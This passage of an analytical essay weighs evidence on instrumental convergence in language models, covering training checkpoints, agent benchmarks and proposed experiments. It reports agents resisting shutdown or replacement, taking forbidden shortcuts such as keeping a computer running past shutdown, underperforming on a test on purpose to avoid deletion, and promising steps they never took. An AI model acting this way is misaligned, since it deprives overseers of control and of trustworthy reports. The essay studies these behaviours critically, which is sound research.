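Alparslan and his co-authors used the tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers release saved copies, called checkpoints, from successive stages. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The table shows five of the 16 checkpoints. Its last column shows how often a second judge model agreed with the first on whether an answer counted.

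| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | Answers counted, out of 76 | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 19 | 75% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 29 | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 35 | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 17 | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 | 88% |

The fall from the first stage to the last is fairly well supported. Of the 19 answers that counted at the first stage, 13 no longer counted at the last, and only three new ones did. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because the two judges disagreed about nearly half the answers there, and the rates at the neighbouring checkpoints were 34.2% and 38.2%. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the later checkpoints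 produced longer reasoning before giving a plan, the judge may have received fewer finished plans.

As Alparslan and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning that rewards correct mathematics gives a model little reason to seek power, so the fall doesn't refute the convergence thesis. It does raise doubt about whether the earlier answers came from reasoning about means and ends, because one might then expect more training in reasoning to make them more common. The fall fits better with the model having picked up a way of talking that later training made rarer. But a model that reasons better might also notice that these tasks give it no good reason to deceive anyone, or might leave its reasons out of the answer.

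### Agents with assigned tasks

Experiments in which models can act bear more directly on the thesis. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven kinds of office work, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or finishing some analyses before a computer's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's computing credits or keeping the computer running past the shutdown time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

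The comparisons between versions of the same tasks are more informative than the low overall rate. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task, and only once if it didn't. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved method worked and in 37 if it didn't. The models responded mostly to whether the shortcut would get the job done. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, though it should have if they were only acting out a dramatic story.

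Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, studied self-preservation. They count any behaviour that stops, postpones or undoes an attempt to shut an agent down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, whatever the agent's reason. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated human leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. Some of these self-preservation episodes were cases where the agent protested and then complied, but in 70% of them the human never got the outcome they needed.

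They also wrote pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but change who or what it would harm. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary piece of software (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%). In these cases the agents seem to be protecting some purpose or some people. Another pair, however, suggests that agents protect themselves. They answered a knowledge test wrongly on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when nothing depended on the score.

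Testing convergence requires changing the final goal while keeping the surroundings and the available means fixed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed the means along with the goal, because each of their tasks had its own shortcut, and they write that this kind of evidence does not by itself establish convergence across final goals. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues chose goals at random. Their agents worked for hospitals, support desks and software teams, and none had a goal as strange as counting sand. Neither team measured whether agents tried to build better tools.

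### Imitation as a shared cause

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Much of that text is about people who try to stay alive, save money or outwit rivals, and who explain their reasons for doing so. A model can learn to continue such passages without working out that survival or money would be useful to it.

In 2023, Hadshar discussed experiments in which language models gave answers indicating a willingness to acquire resources and preserve their goals. She wrote that the models might express such desires merely because their training data contained similar text, and that expressing a desire is different from acting on it.

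If she is right, evolved drives reach machines indirectly, through the writing of people who have those drives. The shared cause that weakens the human record then weakens the machine record too. Fifteen language models trained on overlapping text are no more independent than Galton's peoples with a common ancestor. But text cannot be the only cause of the models' behavior. Self-preservation in the 2026 experiments ranged from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two models from one developer, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were near opposite ends of the range. Those models were presumably pretrained on much the same text, so later training must have made a large difference.

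Imitation is easiest to detect when an agent has no goal. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where agents use up energy and die when it runs out. The agents could look for food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. The instructions described the world but set no objective. An agent without a final goal has no instrumental reason to stay alive, yet the agents foraged and reproduced. When two GPT-4o agents began with little energy and no food in reach, attacks occurred in 83.3% of trials.

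Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. Calling the situation a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%, which suggests that the models were responding to the wording. However, the reported percentages fit only six trials per condition, so the comparison may be between five attacks and one. A world with energy, death and offspring also seems to have an unstated aim, which the models may have inferred.

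Some of the same models did worse at an assigned task when it became dangerous. GPT-4o always obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure along a safe path, but obeyed only a third of the time when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed every time. An agent that cared only about treasure would also have had no reason to set out if it expected to die before reaching it, so GPT-4o's behavior doesn't show that it put survival above its goal.

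An attack by a starving agent is also weak evidence of ambition. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a paper on communities of language-model agents, counts taking what one needs to survive as self-preservation and gathering more than that as power-seeking. The convergence thesis predicts both, but arguments about machines taking over the world depend on power-seeking.

A model can learn reasons from text as well as behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short written exchanges in which an AI system defends its continued operation. In one exchange, the system is asked whether it is alive and answers that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The behaviour carried over when the researchers tested the models in 36 longer conversations. An agent that says it must keep running to finish its work may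 therefore be repeating a reason it learned from its training text.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and interprets this as the models repeating how humans talk about survival. That may be right, but the experiment measured only what the models wrote, and a model that had reasoned about survival would write the same things.

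The best evidence for imitation comes from changing what models read. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only how much each version read about AI. They then asked each version what an AI assistant would do in various scenarios, offering one acceptable choice and one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with many undesirable goals. Some questions came from articles for which the researchers had also written matching training documents, and others from textbooks for which they had not. The table shows how often each version made the bad choice.

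| Writing about AI in the training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Avoiding shutdown was equally useful to all four versions, so usefulness cannot explain these differences. The differences also partly persisted after later training as a helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on the usual text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained with extra good examples.

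But a model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a rate of 45% is hardly a sign of strong ambition. The model also only chose between two written options, which is far from acting in the world. And Tice and colleagues removed writing about AI but left in the rest of human literature, including writing about merchants and generals. The 31% rate that remained could reflect those human examples, uncertainty about the questions or some reasoning about means, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

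Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reads the evidence in nearly the opposite way. He attributes self-preservation in recent agents to instrumental convergence in systems that have goals, tools and some awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. It is plausible that the agents have no such instinct, but they could still be imitating creatures that do, because a model can copy instinctive behaviour without having the instinct.

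### Heylighen's case against orthogonality in language models

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models also take on human values, and that this removes the danger Bostrom described. He begins by contrasting models with organisms, which must constantly maintain themselves and have drives from natural selection that help them do so. A language model, he argues, does not maintain itself. It stops if the electricity fails, and its goals come from whoever types the request.

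Heylighen argues that a model without drives still acquires preferences, because human authors' values affect which words are likely to follow others. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". It learns what is true and what is good from the same sentences. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent, does not apply to language models.

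Heylighen adds that separating the two would cripple any intelligence. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ (30⁶⁰) possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. People cope because their many different values direct their attention to what is relevant. He argues that an agent that judged everything by a single goal would lack that guidance, so it could never work out how to remove every obstacle to making paperclips.

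Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen because chess programs defeat the best human players with only one goal, winning, and contain no rule about killing innocent people. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible games because they can estimate which positions are promising. An agent does need some way to ignore most possibilities, but it is not obvious that it needs human ethics for that. Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and the world doesn't. That difference makes a single-minded agent harder to build, but it does not show that building one is impossible. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so facts about how present models learn cannot refute it. Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about which minds people are likely to build.

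He also holds that a language model chooses intermediate steps because they are plausible given human experience, not just because they might lead to the goal. He says a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using people as raw material, which seems right for an ordinary request to an ordinary model. But human experience also makes raising money, hiring help and buying equipment very plausible first steps in almost any large project. Heylighen's own account therefore suggests that models would converge a good deal on familiar means, within the limits of human decency.

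It is harder to say how much decency models absorb from human text. People value their own survival as well as kindness, and a model could learn both. In the simulated landscape, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the same conditions in which GPT-4o attacked, and people behave in both ways.

Thorstad is similarly optimistic about what models understand. He asked one what a superintelligent computer would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it immediately gave moral reasons for refusing to pursue the aim in that way. He argues that systems that understand this much would not need such crudely stated goals. But a model's explanation of what it ought to do is limited evidence about what it will do. In the episodes where agents preserved themselves, their words matched their actions only 43% of the time, and in 35% they promised to take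 the required step and never did.

### Prediction by resemblance

In 2012, Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they meant to give it. If it is created directly from a human template, it may inherit human motives, which he called "predictability through inheritance". If neither method applies, a forecaster can use convergent instrumental reasons.

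His example of inheritance was a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a person's brain. Even there he advised caution, because the copying process or later enhancements could corrupt the person's values. A language model is a much looser copy. It learns from what people write, and people write more about wars and love affairs than about ordinary days. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant, a role unlike most human lives.

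Still, if models inherit something from people, we can learn about them from human history. The inference would rest on models' resemblance to people, not on convergence. A doctor can estimate a child's adult height from the parents' heights without believing that height is useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, a forecaster could expect a language model to favour better tools because people do, even if most possible minds would not.

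Resemblance to humans also supports different predictions from convergence. It gives no reason to expect only people's acquisitive behavior. A model that resembles people should show some of their generosity, group loyalty and perhaps occasional suspicion of new machines, whether or not these traits help with its goal. Predictions based on resemblance should become less accurate as training moves away from human examples. The OLMo-3 results are consistent with this, since answers resembling human scheming became rarer as reinforcement learning went on, but results from one family of models aren't enough to establish a general rule.

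A model with a strange goal might still pursue it in a human way. Asked to count the grains of sand on a beach, a language model would probably suggest a budget, a survey team and sampling equipment, because that is how people organise large counts. Human history could then be a fair guide to the model's methods but almost no guide to its goal. If natural selection ever took hold among AI systems, it would also make them resemble evolved creatures, for reasons unrelated to text.

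### Telling imitation from reasoning

People learn to plan partly by copying others, so a system can both imitate and reason. If a model learned from books how to choose means to an end, and then did so correctly for a goal that no book mentions, it would be reasoning in every sense that matters for the convergence thesis. Experimenters therefore need situations in which the useful action differs from what a person would usually do.

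| Change to the experiment | Prediction if the agent reasons from its goal | Prediction if it imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| A tempting resource becomes useless for the goal | It leaves the resource alone | It often takes the resource anyway |
| An identical copy will finish the work | It accepts shutdown | It still objects |
| Shutdown would serve the goal | It shuts itself down | It hesitates or objects |
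| The wording changes but the incentives do not | It behaves as before | Its behaviour changes |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts has already tested the first prediction, and the result supported the reasoning explanation, though only for office tasks. The idea for testing the second comes from Bostrom. Software can make exact duplicates of itself, so an agent that cares only about its goal need not care much whether one particular copy survives, whereas few people would be consoled to know that a duplicate would finish their work. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by making the work less likely to fail without the agent. The share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited the task fell by about half, to roughly 6%, while the share in which they resisted and cited their own fate did not change. When the researchers threatened a restriction instead of permanent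 deletion, the agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes instead of 10%, and cited the task as often as before. Both kinds of self-preservation may therefore exist in the same set of models, although the reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a simple test of whether a dislike of shutdown can override a model's assigned goal. The model is told to get as many points as possible. It chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length researchers can vary. Shutdown takes away no points, so a model that cared only about points would always choose 3. If it switched to 2 as the shutdown grew longer, its instructions could not explain the change. Researchers could add a version in which the goal is to use as little electricity as possible. An agent reasoning from that goal should welcome being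 switched off.

Tests of wording have given mixed results. The word "game" apparently changed GPT-4o's behavior a lot in the simulated landscape, but in the self-preservation scenarios, telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. It is also hard to change the wording without changing the incentives, because an agent told it is playing a game may reasonably conclude that nobody will get hurt.

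None of these designs yet tests whether agents with many different goals would want better tools. An experiment on that could compare an agent's choices with a calculated answer. Suppose an agent must make a number of identical tokens, and the experimenter draws the number at random from 1 to 100. Each token takes a minute by hand. The agent can instead spend 20 minutes building a machine that makes a token every 12 seconds. For an order of N tokens, the machine saves time if

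20 + N / 5 < N

which is true whenever N is more than 25. The machine is therefore worth building for 75 of the 100 possible orders. An agent that reasons well will build it for those and work by hand for the smaller ones. A model with a borrowed enthusiasm for machinery would also build it to make ten tokens, wasting 12 minutes. Experimenters could then replace the tokens with meaningless symbols and the orders with stranger goals, to see whether the agent's choices still followed the calculation.

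The figure of 75 depends on the range of orders the experimenter chose, just as the theorems about random goals depend on how one draws the goals. So the experiment would show whether an agent recognises a useful tool, not how many possible goals make tools useful. It would reveal more if run on both a language model and an agent that learned from reward alone, like the hide-and-seek players. If both built the machine for the same orders, human text would not be necessary to explain the choice. The comparison would be uneven, because an agent trained from nothing in a small world knows only that world, while a language model has learned from records of human experience. The fairest test would use an agent that could plan in the real world and had learned nothing from people, but that is much harder to build than either.
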